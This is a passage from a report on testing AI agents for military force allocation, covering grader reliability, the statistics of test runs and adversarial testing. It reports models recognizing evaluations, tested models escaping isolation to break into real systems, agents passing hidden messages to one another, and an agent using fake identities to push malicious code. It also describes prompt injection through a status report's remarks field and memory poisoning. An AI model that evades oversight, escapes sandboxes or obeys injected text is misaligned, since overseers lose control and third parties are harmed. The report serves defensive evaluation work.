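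They also point out that the parallel with cars is limited, because developers can describe weather, road types and speeds fairly well in advance, but a contested theater is much harder to describe. An enemy will also search for the conditions an agent handles worst. Sensors can detect some departures from a car's domain, such as nightfall, more easily than software can detect when an agent has left its envelope. Software can check that a status report is less than 12 hours old, but a forged report with a fresh time stamp would pass. Testers should therefore define the envelope as far as possible in terms that software can measure, and list the conditions it can't measure as remaining doubts.

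### Fixed checks on the trajectory

Within the envelope, testers can specify which steps the agent must take and which it must never take, and let it choose the rest. For instance, the agent must query a company's current status before proposing to move it, and must never try to change the movement database. A simple program can check every log for these steps, regardless of how the agent words its queries or what other steps it takes.

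Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-Eval*, a set of 300 tasks for agents, use such checks as a gate on the score:

Score = safety × (*a* × completion + *b* × robustness), where *a* + *b* = 1

Robustness measures how well the agent recovers when a tool fails. Safety is 0 if the agent takes a forbidden action, which makes the whole score 0. With a completion weight *a* of 0.8 and a robustness weight *b* of 0.2, an agent with a completion score of 0.95 and perfect robustness scores 0.96, or 0 if it takes a forbidden action. This rule suits the force-allocation agent better than an average, which would let a successful crossing make up for the deleted reservation.

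Ye and colleagues also tested whether an AI grader could replace the fixed checks. They gave it the full transcript, including every tool call, and the source code of the grading program. It missed 12 (44 percent) of the 27 safety violations that the fixed checks had caught. When they added the complete audit logs, it missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms. Because there were only 27 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 28 to 63 percent. The comparison also somewhat favored the fixed checks, because it counted only violations for which someone had already written a rule.

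### How reliable AI graders are

Testers want AI graders because human review is slow. For *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), people labeled every step of agents' work on 305 computer tasks, and each task took an annotator 5 to 20 hours. At that rate, reviewing 200 runs of the force-allocation agent would take 1,000 to 4,000 hours, although logs of tool calls should be quicker to read than hundreds of screenshots.

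AI graders agree closely with human judges when they apply a detailed written standard one item at a time. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), a GPT-5.5 grader agreed with human judgments on 96 percent of 941 decisions. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) reports 91.8 percent exact agreement between its grader and three psychologists over 1,080 items. In the most common disagreement, the grader gave full credit for a criterion the agent had only partly met. *LiveMCP-101* (2025) measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Kappa was above 0.85 for final results and above 0.78 for trajectories.

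Judging a long run as a whole is harder. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen et al., 2026) compared three AI graders with the majority verdict of three people on 200 runs by coding agents. The graders agreed with the majority only 68.5 to 72 percent of the time on whether the agent had done what its instructions required. Two of them agreed 92.5 and 98 percent of the time on the narrower question of whether the agent had made unnecessary changes to its computing environment.

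Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern. The table gives macro-F1, a score out of 100 that combines precision and recall, weighting rare and common answers equally. The human score comes from a second person who labeled the same steps independently.

| Question about each step | Best AI grader overall | Second human |
|---|---|---|
| Which part of the task was the agent working on? | 97.0 | 98.4 |
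| Did the step complete that part? | 94.3 | 97.6 |
| Did the step make progress? | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Was that part of the task possible at all? | 61.9 | 91.6 |

The low score for feasibility is a serious problem for military planning, where a grader has to notice, for example, that a convoy can't cross a destroyed bridge. People labeled 15.3 percent of the cases impossible, while the AI grader labeled only 5.1 percent impossible. Letting the model reason longer made its judgments more optimistic, so more computing time may not fix this weakness.

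AI graders also have biases that could affect a test. *BabelJudge* (2026) describes graders that give longer trajectories higher scores even when the extra steps add nothing, and graders that miss wrong values in a tool call, such as a query about the 2nd transport company instead of the 12th. Richard and colleagues cite work in which rewriting an agent's stated reasoning without changing its actions raised graders' false-positive rates by up to 90 percent. Testers could reduce that risk by showing the grader only the tool calls and their results.

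Suppose 20 of 1,000 runs contain an unauthorized step. An AI grader with the error rates measured in the *ScopeBench* audit would flag all 20, plus about 9.5 percent of the 980 clean runs, or 93 false alarms. Officers would read 113 runs instead of 1,000. But if the grader missed 44 percent of violations, as in *Claw-Eval*, it would find only about 11 of the 20, and a report of no violations would be weak evidence that none had occurred. These results support Richard and colleagues' conclusion that AI graders are better suited to exploring and sorting runs than to certifying a system.

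### Rules enforced at the tool call

Grading finds a bad step after the agent has taken it. A rule enforced at the tool call can prevent the step, because the control loop passes each call through a separate program that blocks calls that break the rule. For the force-allocation agent, the program could block any proposal to the commander that moves a company reserved elsewhere.

Written instructions are a poor substitute. *ScopeBench* stated the same limits either in a casual message or as formal rules of engagement, and the formal wording made no consistent difference to the violation rate. Do and colleagues compared written rules with narrower tools, such as an editor that can change only one function in a program. They ran Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025, in two agent frameworks and averaged 11 kinds of misbehavior:

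| What the agent received | Misbehavior, smolagents | Misbehavior, OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| No added rules or tools | 12.8% | 18.2% |
| Written rules | 13.0% | 17.0% |
| All the narrow tools | 10.5% | 15.8% |
| Only the rules and tools relevant to each task | 6.1% | 12.3% |

Narrow tools can make an agent less useful. When agents in smolagents received all the narrow tools at once, the task failure rate rose from 32 to 53 percent, partly because agents chose the wrong tool. Selecting the relevant tools for each task reduced the rate to 24 percent. The agents in OpenHands also kept a general file editor and a command line, which they could still use to make changes that the narrow tools would have prevented.

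The force-allocation agent could similarly bypass its rule by deleting a company's reservation, so that the program finds no conflict and lets the proposal through. The agent therefore also needs a read-only database account. Even then, the program can check only that the company is free, and an officer still has to judge whether moving it is wise.

### One narrow claim and its evidence

An assurance case for the force-allocation agent could combine these methods. The details here are invented. The first part of the claim is that, for the next 90 days and within the envelope for the 12 transport companies, officers will find at least 85 percent of the agent's proposals acceptable. The second part is that no proposal will reach the commander if the movement database shows the company is reserved elsewhere.

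The main evidence is the test of 200 secret scenarios, in which a panel of officers from outside the program office accepted 186 proposals. The testers drew the scenarios from across the envelope and included some where the right answer was to move nothing. Fixed checks on all 200 logs found three attempts to change the database, all of which the read-only account blocked. An AI grader flagged 30 runs. Officers read those and 40 others chosen at random, and found two accepted proposals that relied on outdated reports. That leaves 184 acceptable proposals, or 92 percent of the 200. In a separate test, engineers sent the blocking program 500 proposals, 100 of them for companies with reservations, and it stopped exactly those 100.

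The argument has to include the reasons these results apply to the agent in service. The scenarios cover the conditions in which the headquarters will use the agent. Each night, technicians restore the model version, databases and empty memory that the testers used, so on day 60 the agent starts from the same state as in the test. Every proposal passes through the blocking program before it reaches the commander's screen, and the agent can't alter the data the program reads. The claimed rate is 85 percent, although the test result was 92, because another 200 scenarios could go somewhat worse.

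Some doubt remains because no person has read 130 of the runs and the officers on the panel may all miss the same errors. The three attempted changes show that the agent sometimes ignores its limits, so a mistake in setting up the account would be dangerous. The movement database may also be wrong, and an enemy may forge reports. The headquarters should name an officer to take responsibility for these doubts and to withdraw the approval if the model, tools or databases change.

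A broad claim would need far more evidence. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written largely by staff of the Pentagon's AI office, proposes a standard top-level claim for any AI system. The claim is that the system will do its job at every stage of its life, without unacceptable risks, as long as people use it within a stated scope. If that scope is force allocation in general, the 200 scenarios cannot support the claim, because they included no screening units, no forged reports and no agent with six months of notes.

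Kapusta and colleagues expect developers to divide the top-level claim into smaller ones and to keep reassessing the system after fielding. Used that way, the framework is compatible with narrow claims. But a program office could show good evidence for one small claim and ask an official to accept the top-level claim.

Narrow claims limit how useful the agent is in battle, because conditions will go beyond those the claims cover. If the screening unit suffers losses, the staff will want the agent's help to replace it. But the assurance case gives them no grounds to trust the agent's answer, so they would have to find a replacement themselves.

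## How far test runs predict behavior in service

A headquarters that approves the force-allocation agent for 90 days because it did well in 200 test scenarios is predicting that it will also do well in service. This prediction depends on two premises. The first is that the test included enough independent runs, each giving fresh evidence about how often the agent fails. Officers would learn very little from three runs, even in a perfect copy of the headquarters. The second is that the process under test is the one that will run in service, with the same model, memory, data and kinds of request. If status reports always arrived on time in the simulator but sometimes arrived late in service, officers would learn little even from a million runs.

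### What a clean record supports

Suppose the agent completes *n* independent runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers conventionally look for the failure rate that would produce a record this clean only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This *p* is the upper bound on the failure rate at 95 percent confidence. When the number of runs, *n*, is more than a few dozen, *p* is close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

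| Clean runs | Upper bound on failure rate | Reliability supported |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 5% | 95% |
| 299 | 1% | 99% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

The true failure rate may be much lower than the bound, or even zero, but testers can't establish that from the runs. A single failure raises the number of runs needed to support 99 percent reliability from 299 to 473. If engineers then change the agent to fix the fault, it becomes a new test article and, strictly, the count starts again.

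At ten requests a day, the headquarters would run the agent 900 times in 90 days, so a failure rate of 1 percent would mean about nine failures. Officers could accept nine mediocre proposals, but probably not nine that would leave an attacking force unprotected.

The same reasoning applies to the invented assurance case, in which officers had 184 acceptable proposals out of 200. If the scenarios were independent, that result supports a true rate of at least about 88 percent, so the claim of 85 percent was reasonable. The blocking program stopped all 100 proposals that used reserved companies. The number of runs alone supports only 97 percent reliability, but engineers can also read the program's code and check that it treats every reserved company alike. Nobody can check a language model that way, so the number of runs matters more for the model than for the program.

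### Why repeating a scenario adds less than it seems

The formula gives an upper bound of 1 percent on the failure rate after 300 clean runs. But the testers may have written only 30 scenarios and run each ten times. The ten runs of one river crossing share the same terrain, reports and deadline. An agent that handles this crossing once will probably handle it again, so the tenth run adds little evidence about other crossings.

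Statisticians describe this overlap with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 if two runs of the same scenario are no more alike than runs of different scenarios, and 1 if a scenario always gives the same result. With an assumed correlation of 0.3:

Design effect = 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3 = 3.7

Effective sample = 300 ÷ 3.7 ≈ 81 runs

Upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/81) ≈ 3.6 percent

Over 900 requests, the number of failures the evidence can't exclude rises from about 9 to about 33. The design effect is only an approximation when there are no failures, but it shows how to spend a fixed budget of 300 runs:

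| Scenarios × runs of each | Effective sample | Upper bound after no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 300 × 1 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 100 × 3 | 188 | 1.6% |
| 30 × 10 | 81 | 3.6% |
| 10 × 30 | 31 | 9.2% |

Testers can't estimate the correlation ρ from a test with no failures, because the estimate depends on how failures cluster in particular scenarios. They have to use a value from earlier tests or estimate one from a finer score than pass or fail.

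Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) provide one such value in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each of 87 professional tasks and found that differences between tasks accounted for 78 percent of the variation in scores. With a correlation of 0.78, the 300 runs would be equivalent to only about 37 independent runs, and the bound would rise to 7.7 percent. This bound is probably too pessimistic for the force-allocation agent. The benchmark deliberately mixes easy tasks with nearly impossible ones, which raises the correlation, while scenarios from one narrow mission envelope should be more alike in difficulty.

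Different scenarios can also be related. If one officer writes all 300, they will all omit whatever that officer forgot. Richard and colleagues warn that correlated errors can make a result look more certain than it is even when the average is about right, so testers would not discover the problem by adding more runs.

### How much agents vary from run to run

Repeating a scenario helps testers find the ones where the agent succeeds on some runs and fails on others. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) uses two measures of this: pass@k, the share of tasks an agent solves at least once in *k* attempts, and pass^k, the share it solves in all *k*.

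The two can be far apart. *ORAgentBench* (2026) covers operations research, the mathematics of planning and allocation, which is closer to the force-allocation agent's work than most benchmarks are. An agent built on DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempted the tasks three times:

| Difficulty | Tasks | Solved at least once | Solved all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 32 | 18 | 7 |
| Medium | 41 | 18 | 6 |
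| Hard | 34 | 11 | 1 |

A vendor could truthfully say that this agent can solve 47 of the 107 tasks, but the 14 it solved on all three attempts matter more to a headquarters that needs a sound plan every time.

An average can hide this kind of variation between runs. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, tested the mid-range model GLM-5.1 five times. The standard deviation of its overall quality score was less than one point on a scale of 100. Yet the model passed 15 of the 32 test points every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. A test report should therefore list results for each scenario.

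Stronger models also produce inconsistent results. Sediqin and colleagues compared five runs per task by five agent configurations on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks in a text-based computer terminal. Of 180 recorded passes, 68 did not hold across all five runs, including 21 of 43 for Claude Fable 5.1, a recent model. On the professional tasks, 18 to 46 percent of 50 tasks changed between pass, partial credit and fail, depending on the model.

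When a recorded pass on the professional tasks proved unstable, repeat runs scored lower on average than the recorded run. Chance alone would produce this drop, because selecting successful runs also tends to select lucky ones. A program office should expect a similar drop after a vendor's demonstration, especially if the vendor chose which run to show.

These figures probably overstate how much the force-allocation agent would vary, because benchmark designers choose difficult tasks and the agent should handle routine transport requests more consistently. Newer models may also be more consistent. On Terminal-Bench, 11 of 19 passes by GPT-5.6 Sol were not reproduced consistently, compared with 11 of 37 for the later GPT-6.1 Sol. But the samples are small, and Claude Opus 5.5 varied more than Opus 5 on the professional tasks.

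Estimates of how much an agent's results vary between runs can themselves differ. In one set of repeats, Sonnet 4.6 changed score band on 25 percent of 87 professional tasks. In another set, which used 50 of those tasks, it changed score band on 46 percent. Five runs are too few to call a scenario stable, because an agent that gets it right 90 percent of the time will still pass all five runs 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵).

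Comparing two versions of an agent takes more runs than program offices may expect. Across 60,000 coding trajectories, Bjarnason and colleagues found that a score could differ by as much as 6 points depending on which run they picked. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), which follows their method, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs of the whole benchmark, and a 1-point improvement about 36. If a program office tests the old and new models once each and finds a 2-point gain, it has very little evidence that the new model is better. Published research also has this weakness. Richard and colleagues cite an analysis of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, in which the effects reported for seven were smaller than the run-to-run noise.

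*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes consistent outcomes across runs from consistent paths and resource use. If an agent takes two minutes to produce a proposal in one run and 40 in another, the slower proposal may reach the commander too late, even though a grader would mark both correct.

Operational testers should also keep runs that fail because of the test infrastructure, such as a dead server. Sediqin and colleagues excluded these runs, which is sensible when comparing models. But if the production server fails, the headquarters has no agent, so those failures belong in an assessment of suitability.

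### Errors over many steps

Long runs give an agent more chances to go wrong. Suppose each step has a 99 percent chance of being right, one error ruins the run, and errors strike independently. Then the chance of completing 20 steps is:

0.99²⁰ ≈ 82 percent

To complete 99 percent of such runs, the agent could make only about one error in every 2,000 steps.

That calculation underestimates the chance of success if the agent can recover from errors. For example, when a misspelled query returns an error message, the agent can correct the spelling and lose only a few seconds. If the agent repairs half its errors, the chance of success rises to about 90 percent (0.995²⁰). If it repairs nine in ten, the chance is 98 percent (0.999²⁰).

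Recovery depends on whether the agent can notice and reverse an error. It can do both with a misspelled query. But an assumption drawn from an outdated note produces no error message, so nothing prompts the agent to reconsider it, and a deleted reservation may be hard to restore. Applying one recovery rate to all errors would therefore understate the risk from the worst ones.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, and it can underestimate or overestimate success when they aren't. If errors cluster in a few difficult runs, more runs will be free of them than the formula predicts. If one bad assumption leads to others, recovery becomes harder as the run goes on. Richard and colleagues cite evaluations of long tasks in which small mistakes and changes of strategy accumulated into failures. The formula is useful for deciding how many steps to give an agent, but testers should measure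 whole runs to predict how often it will succeed. They can measure recovery by introducing faults, such as a timeout of the maintenance database at the fifth step, and counting how often the agent still reaches a sound proposal.

### Whether the simulator resembles the headquarters

Most runs of the force-allocation agent would take place in a simulated theater, because a headquarters can't stage 300 river crossings. Testers therefore have to check the simulator before they rely on it.

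Verification means checking that the simulator's code does what its designers intended, for example that a convoy's travel time equals distance divided by speed. Validation means checking that the simulator resembles reality closely enough for a particular use. Real convoys also stop for fuel and take wrong turns, so a correct calculation can still give bad predictions. If the simulator passes both checks, an official can accredit it for that use. The test director's office has sponsored research on verifying and validating models and on uncertainty quantification, which estimates how wrong a simulator's predictions might be. The work appears in the Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024).

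To validate the simulated theater, testers could record a real exercise with 12 transport companies and then set up the same exercise in the simulator. Suppose 20 percent of the real status reports arrived more than six hours late, but only 5 percent of the simulated ones did. The agent would then have been tested with more timely reports than the headquarters can promise. Engineers could correct the delay and then use the simulator to predict the results of a second exercise. That is a harder check than matching the first exercise, because they could have tuned the simulator to fit data they already had. They could also vary the uncertain inputs. If the share of acceptable proposals stays near 92 percent whether 15 or 25 percent of reports are late, an error within that range hardly matters.

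A simulator is harder to validate for an agent than for a missile because the agent can explore. A missile simulator must model air, gravity and targets accurately along the paths a missile can fly. The force-allocation agent may query a bridge-inspection record that no tester thought to include. If the simulator returns an empty result, the agent may conclude that nobody has inspected the bridge, when the real record shows that it is unsafe. Testers should search the logs for queries the simulator couldn't answer properly, then either exclude those runs from the evidence or extend the simulator and repeat them.

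### When the agent chooses what it reads

In a designed experiment, testers vary conditions, called factors, and assign them to runs at random so that they can trace differences in the results to those factors. This is harder when an agent picks its own sources. Richard and colleagues explain that changing a test condition can also change what the agent retrieves, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the condition from the effect of the information.

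Suppose testers run 100 scenarios on a good network and 100 on a poor one. Officers accept 90 of the agent's proposals on the good network and 70 on the poor one. The logs show that the agent consulted the maintenance database in 95 of the good-network runs but in only 40 of the poor-network runs, where queries were slow. In the other 60, it relied on old notes. The 20-point drop in acceptance could have happened because the network lost data or because the agent switched to worse sources.

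Random assignment still shows that this agent does worse on a poor network, which is a useful operational finding. But the testers can't tell why, so they can't predict how the agent would perform at a headquarters with fresher notes or a faster database. They can't find the cause by comparing the 40 poor-network runs in which the agent used the database with the 60 in which it didn't, because the agent may have skipped the database in the easier cases.

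A better test would also control which source the agent uses. The testers could run another 100 scenarios on the poor network with software that forces the agent to query the database. If officers accept 86 of those proposals, most of the drop came from the choice of sources, and engineers can make the query compulsory. The forced runs help identify the fault, but they don't show how well an agent will perform when it is free to choose its source. To predict performance in service, the testers need the original runs, or new ones if engineers correct the agent.

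### When the agent recognizes a test

A model may also behave differently because a scenario looks like a test. Researchers call the ability to recognize tests evaluation awareness. Invented-sounding unit names, perfectly tidy databases and a calendar with no ordinary business could all reveal that a headquarters is simulated. If the agent then checks its sources more carefully than it would in service, the runs don't measure its normal behavior, and adding more runs doesn't fix that.

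Developers report that AI models often recognize when they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the document in which the developer describes its tests of the model. Anthropic examined the model's internal signals during automated audits of its behavior. In 43 percent of the transcripts, signals that the model was treating the situation as a test were connected to a concrete choice it made. For three earlier Claude models, the figures ranged from 32 to 36 percent.

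The 43 percent does not measure how often results were misleading, because the choices may have been harmless. cheema objects that the system card says little about how much recognizing a test changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. The objection is a good one because testers can tolerate a model that recognizes tests if it acts the same way regardless, a property called evaluation invariance.

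Suppose the force-allocation agent recognizes 43 percent of 300 clean runs as tests, and those runs provide no evidence of how it behaves in service. The other 171 runs would still support an upper bound of about 1.7 percent on its failure rate, compared with about 1 percent for all 300. That loss would be modest, provided the testers can tell which runs the agent recognized and the rest are a fair sample of the scenarios. If the agent recognizes every run, the test sets no upper bound.

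Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. It lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more widespread than the company believes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that part of the report for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, in the October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

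The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted passages, but it made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they did not change their conclusions. The reason for the verdict matters as much to defense testers as the verdict itself. If a model is safe mainly because it can't do much harm, the evidence weakens as soon as a more capable model replaces it.

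Testers can directly measure how recognizing a test affects the force-allocation agent's behavior. They could write each scenario in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test and one assembled from recorded traffic at a real headquarters, and compare how often the agent breaks a rule in each. They could also train a simple program to tell simulated logs from real ones. If the program succeeds, the simulated logs contain clues that the agent could use too. Both methods can show that recognition is affecting the results, but neither can prove that it is absent.

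### Tests that reached real systems

Realistic tests can also cause damage. In July 2026, three organizations discovered that models being tested for cybersecurity skills had acted against real systems. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Meta later reported a similar problem.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company's models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents that should have worked separately used a shared software service to leave messages for one another and pool what they had found. An OpenAI team had noticed such messages in late May, but the leaders who responded to a related security incident in early July did not realize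 the significance of the messages.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests whose instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Claude did have access, because of a misunderstanding with a contractor. A review of 141,006 runs found six in which Claude broke into the systems of real organizations. In four of the six, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. The number of known incidents later rose from three to four. Anthropic then had Claude review 9.2 million flagged transcripts and found no other incidents of similar or worse severity.

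Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave its agents internet access so that the test would reflect what a capable human attacker could do. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

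The models in these tests had been told to attack something and ran without safeguards that protect the public versions, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often an office agent would misbehave. Ten in 122 is a poor estimate of a failure rate even for the same test, because one model accounted for most of the actions and the runs weren't independent. AISI found that later agents discovered and used accounts and files that an earlier one had left behind. OpenAI's runs weren't independent either. A leak between runs therefore makes failure rates harder to estimate, besides being a security fault.

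In the Anthropic cases, the models mistook reality for a test. Mythos 5 reasoned that its action would be unacceptable on the real internet, but wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation and went ahead. An experimental Claude model eventually realized that its target was real and stopped. A model that believes it is being tested can therefore behave worse than it would in service, as well as better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behave better in tests because of improved training or because they recognize the evaluation. The improvement should carry over to service only if it comes from training.

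The test range for the force-allocation agent should have no route to the live logistics network, and engineers should try to find one before each test. Written instructions to stay inside the range cannot replace this isolation, although accurate instructions help. Anthropic thinks Claude probably would not have gone onto the internet if its instructions had clearly stated which systems were in scope. Fictional units should have names that no real unit has, because a stray message could otherwise dispatch real trucks. Staff should watch the runs live and be able to stop them, since AISI's general security monitoring detected its problem only afterward. Between runs, technicians should erase everything the agent could have written, including files in shared services.

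Testers should also check that every scenario has an acceptable answer and lets the agent report that the task is impossible. At OpenAI, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages during the incident. Some of AISI's agents had faulty instructions implying that they could not succeed within the rules. The test of the force-allocation agent already includes cases where the right answer is to move nothing, so testers would need to add only a few where no available company can arrive in time.

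Isolation makes tests somewhat less realistic. An agent that never reaches a live database won't encounter its real delays and errors, so testers would have to reproduce these in the simulator. For a logistics agent this seems worthwhile, because a recorded copy of the databases preserves most of what matters. Realistic testing in isolation is harder for an agent that has to search the open internet, because a recorded copy will always lack some of the pages it requests.

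### What thousands of cheap runs can buy

Repeated tests cost far less for software agents than for missiles. Suppose a run of the force-allocation agent costs $2 in computing and takes ten minutes. The 2,995 runs needed to support 99.9 percent reliability would cost about $6,000 and, with 100 copies running at once, would take about five hours. Firing 2,995 missiles at $1 million each would cost about $3 billion.

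Missile testers need far fewer trials than testers of AI agents because they understand the physics. Engineers can calculate how a motor will burn in colder air, then check the calculation with a few firings. There is no comparable theory of language models, but test runs are cheap, so testers can partly compensate by doing many more of them.

The time needed to judge runs limits the advantage of having many of them. An officer who needs 15 minutes to judge a proposal would take about 750 hours to judge 2,995 of them, or nearly 19 working weeks. Fixed software checks for forbidden steps take almost no time. Large numbers of runs can therefore support strong claims about whether an agent takes forbidden actions that software can detect, but much weaker claims about whether its proposals are wise.

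Rerunning the same scenarios also adds only limited information. With 30 scenarios and a correlation of 0.3, the effective sample cannot exceed 30 ÷ 0.3 = 100 runs, however often the testers repeat them, so the upper bound never falls below about 3 percent. Software can generate thousands of variants by changing the weather, the deadline or the number of working trucks, but variants of the same 30 scenarios remain correlated. The testers would gain more by asking other commands for records of exercises that went wrong.

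Cheap runs are particularly useful for studying rare conditions. Testers can save the state of a simulated run at its sixth step, change one status report, and rerun the rest a thousand times, which no missile tester can do in mid-flight. They can also devote half their runs to flooded roads, even if floods affect only 5 percent of requests, as long as they weight the results afterwards. If the agent fails 4 percent of the time on flooded roads and 1 percent elsewhere:

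Failure rate in service = 0.05 × 4% + 0.95 × 1% = 1.15 percent

The unweighted average of the test runs would be 2.5 percent. This correction works only while the 5 percent figure holds, and an enemy who knows the agent's weakness could make bad roads much more common.

Running more simulations cannot correct a simulator that is wrong, so some of the budget should go to live trials with real staff. Twenty live trials are far too few to establish a low failure rate, since even a perfect record would leave an upper bound of about 14 percent on that rate, but they can expose a bad simulator. For example, a simulator might predict that officers will accept 92 percent of proposals, but they accept only 12 of 20 in the live trials. If the prediction were right, a result that low would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 such tests.

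## Testing against an adversary who adapts

A failure rate of 1 percent is a useful prediction as long as the conditions that make an agent fail arise by chance, but an enemy will look for those conditions and create them on purpose.

A random fault is a failure that nobody intended. For example, a transport company's radio breaks down, its status report arrives nine hours late, and the force-allocation agent plans with an outdated truck count. Testers can estimate how often reports arrive late and how often a late report misleads the agent.

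In a fixed attack, the attacker prepares the attack in advance and doesn't adapt it to the target. If testers run the agent against 500 hostile documents that researchers have published, they learn how well it resists those 500 documents.

In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the attack in response to the particular system and its defense. For example, if the agent ignores a forged report, the attacker rewrites it and tries again.

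Suppose testers try 1,000 different forged reports. The agent always ignores 999 of them, but the other one misleads it in 80 percent of runs. The average success rate is only 0.08 percent, but an enemy who finds the report that works will send only that one and succeed 80 percent of the time. The average is the right measure for random faults because nobody chooses which fault comes next. For an adaptive attacker, testers need the success rate of the best attack the enemy could find with its time, skill and access.

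### A small chance, tried often

Even an attacker who never improves can succeed by trying repeatedly. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance and the attempts are independent:

Chance that 100 attempts all fail = 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37 percent

Chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent

If attempts succeed or fail independently, an agent that resists 99 percent of them will probably fail at least once against an attacker who makes 100. The attacker's actual chance of success can be higher or lower when attempts are related. For example, suppose one forged report in 100 always works and the other 99 never do. An attacker who picks a report at random and sends it 100 times has a 1 percent chance of success.

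An attacker who learns does better than the formula predicts. If the first 50 failures teach the attacker enough to raise the chance from 1 to 5 percent per attempt:

1 − (0.99⁵⁰ × 0.95⁵⁰) ≈ 95 percent

The formula also leaves out where the attempts take place. An enemy with access to the same commercial model can build a rough copy of the agent, fail 99 times in private, and send the headquarters only the attack that worked. The defenders would get no warning from the failed attempts.

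### The two established cyber tests

The Pentagon already tests its systems against people who try to break in. In a cooperative vulnerability and penetration assessment, cyber specialists working for the operational test agency examine a system with the help of its program office and administrators. They scan the software, inspect its settings and try to get past its defenses. Their report describes the weaknesses they found and how an attacker could exploit them, so the program can fix them before a harder test.

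In an adversarial assessment, a red team of authorized attackers imitates an enemy while typical users carry out a mission with the system. The operational test agency reports how far the red team got, whether the defenders noticed and responded, how long recovery took, and how the attack affected the mission.

The length of each test depends on the system. In its 2014 procedures, the test director's office suggested at least one to two weeks of dedicated testing for an adversarial assessment. The reconnaissance beforehand could take longer, but an intelligence service can prepare for years.

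A bad test result does not necessarily keep a system out of service. DOT&E found in 2015 that an Air Force accounting system was not effective, suitable or able to survive cyberattacks. By 2018 the Air Force had made the system effective and suitable, but it still could not survive cyberattacks. It now serves up to 16,600 people.

The Air Force plans deployments of units, people and equipment with DCAPES, one of the existing systems most similar to the force-allocation agent. In the 2024 operational test of DCAPES, Air Force testers departed from the approved plan and collected only surveys, so DOT&E could not judge whether the system would survive a cyberattack. The Air Force approved its full deployment that December.

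The test director's Cyber Assessment Program also sends red teams into military exercises and supports long-running campaigns. In fiscal 2025, red teams used their access to networks at commands around the world to prepare attacks on other regions, as a patient enemy might. But commanders allowed only controlled, low-impact effects during exercises, because a more damaging attack could ruin the training. A red team might therefore show that it could corrupt an agent's memory but be unable to show how the headquarters would respond.

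DOT&E also reports that red teams are finding it harder to gain and keep access to networks, and that they need more resources. Better defenses could explain part of the difficulty, but a red team that lags behind real attackers will also fail more often, which makes a defense look stronger than it is.

### What agents add

An intruder might need a stolen password or a programming error to attack the headquarters' server. An agent gives the intruder another way in because it acts on what it reads.

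In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places hostile instructions in material that an agent reads, and the agent may follow them. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), attributes this vulnerability to current agents generally combining their developers' trusted instructions and outside data into a single input, so the model has to determine which parts to obey. An attacker could use the remarks field of a status report to instruct the force-allocation agent to leave one transport company out of every proposal, and a scan for outdated software would not find this attack.

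The attacker may not have to enter the network, because an agent that reads foreign websites or intercepted messages for an intelligence staff may be reading text that the attacker wrote.

Memory poisoning prolongs such an attack by putting a false or hostile note in the agent's memory, where it can influence later work after the original document is gone. If the force-allocation agent handles ten requests a day for 90 days, a false note saved at the end of day 5 could affect the remaining 850 requests. Restoring a clean memory every night would limit the damage to one day, but technicians would also have to remove the document that caused the note, or the agent might read it again the next morning.

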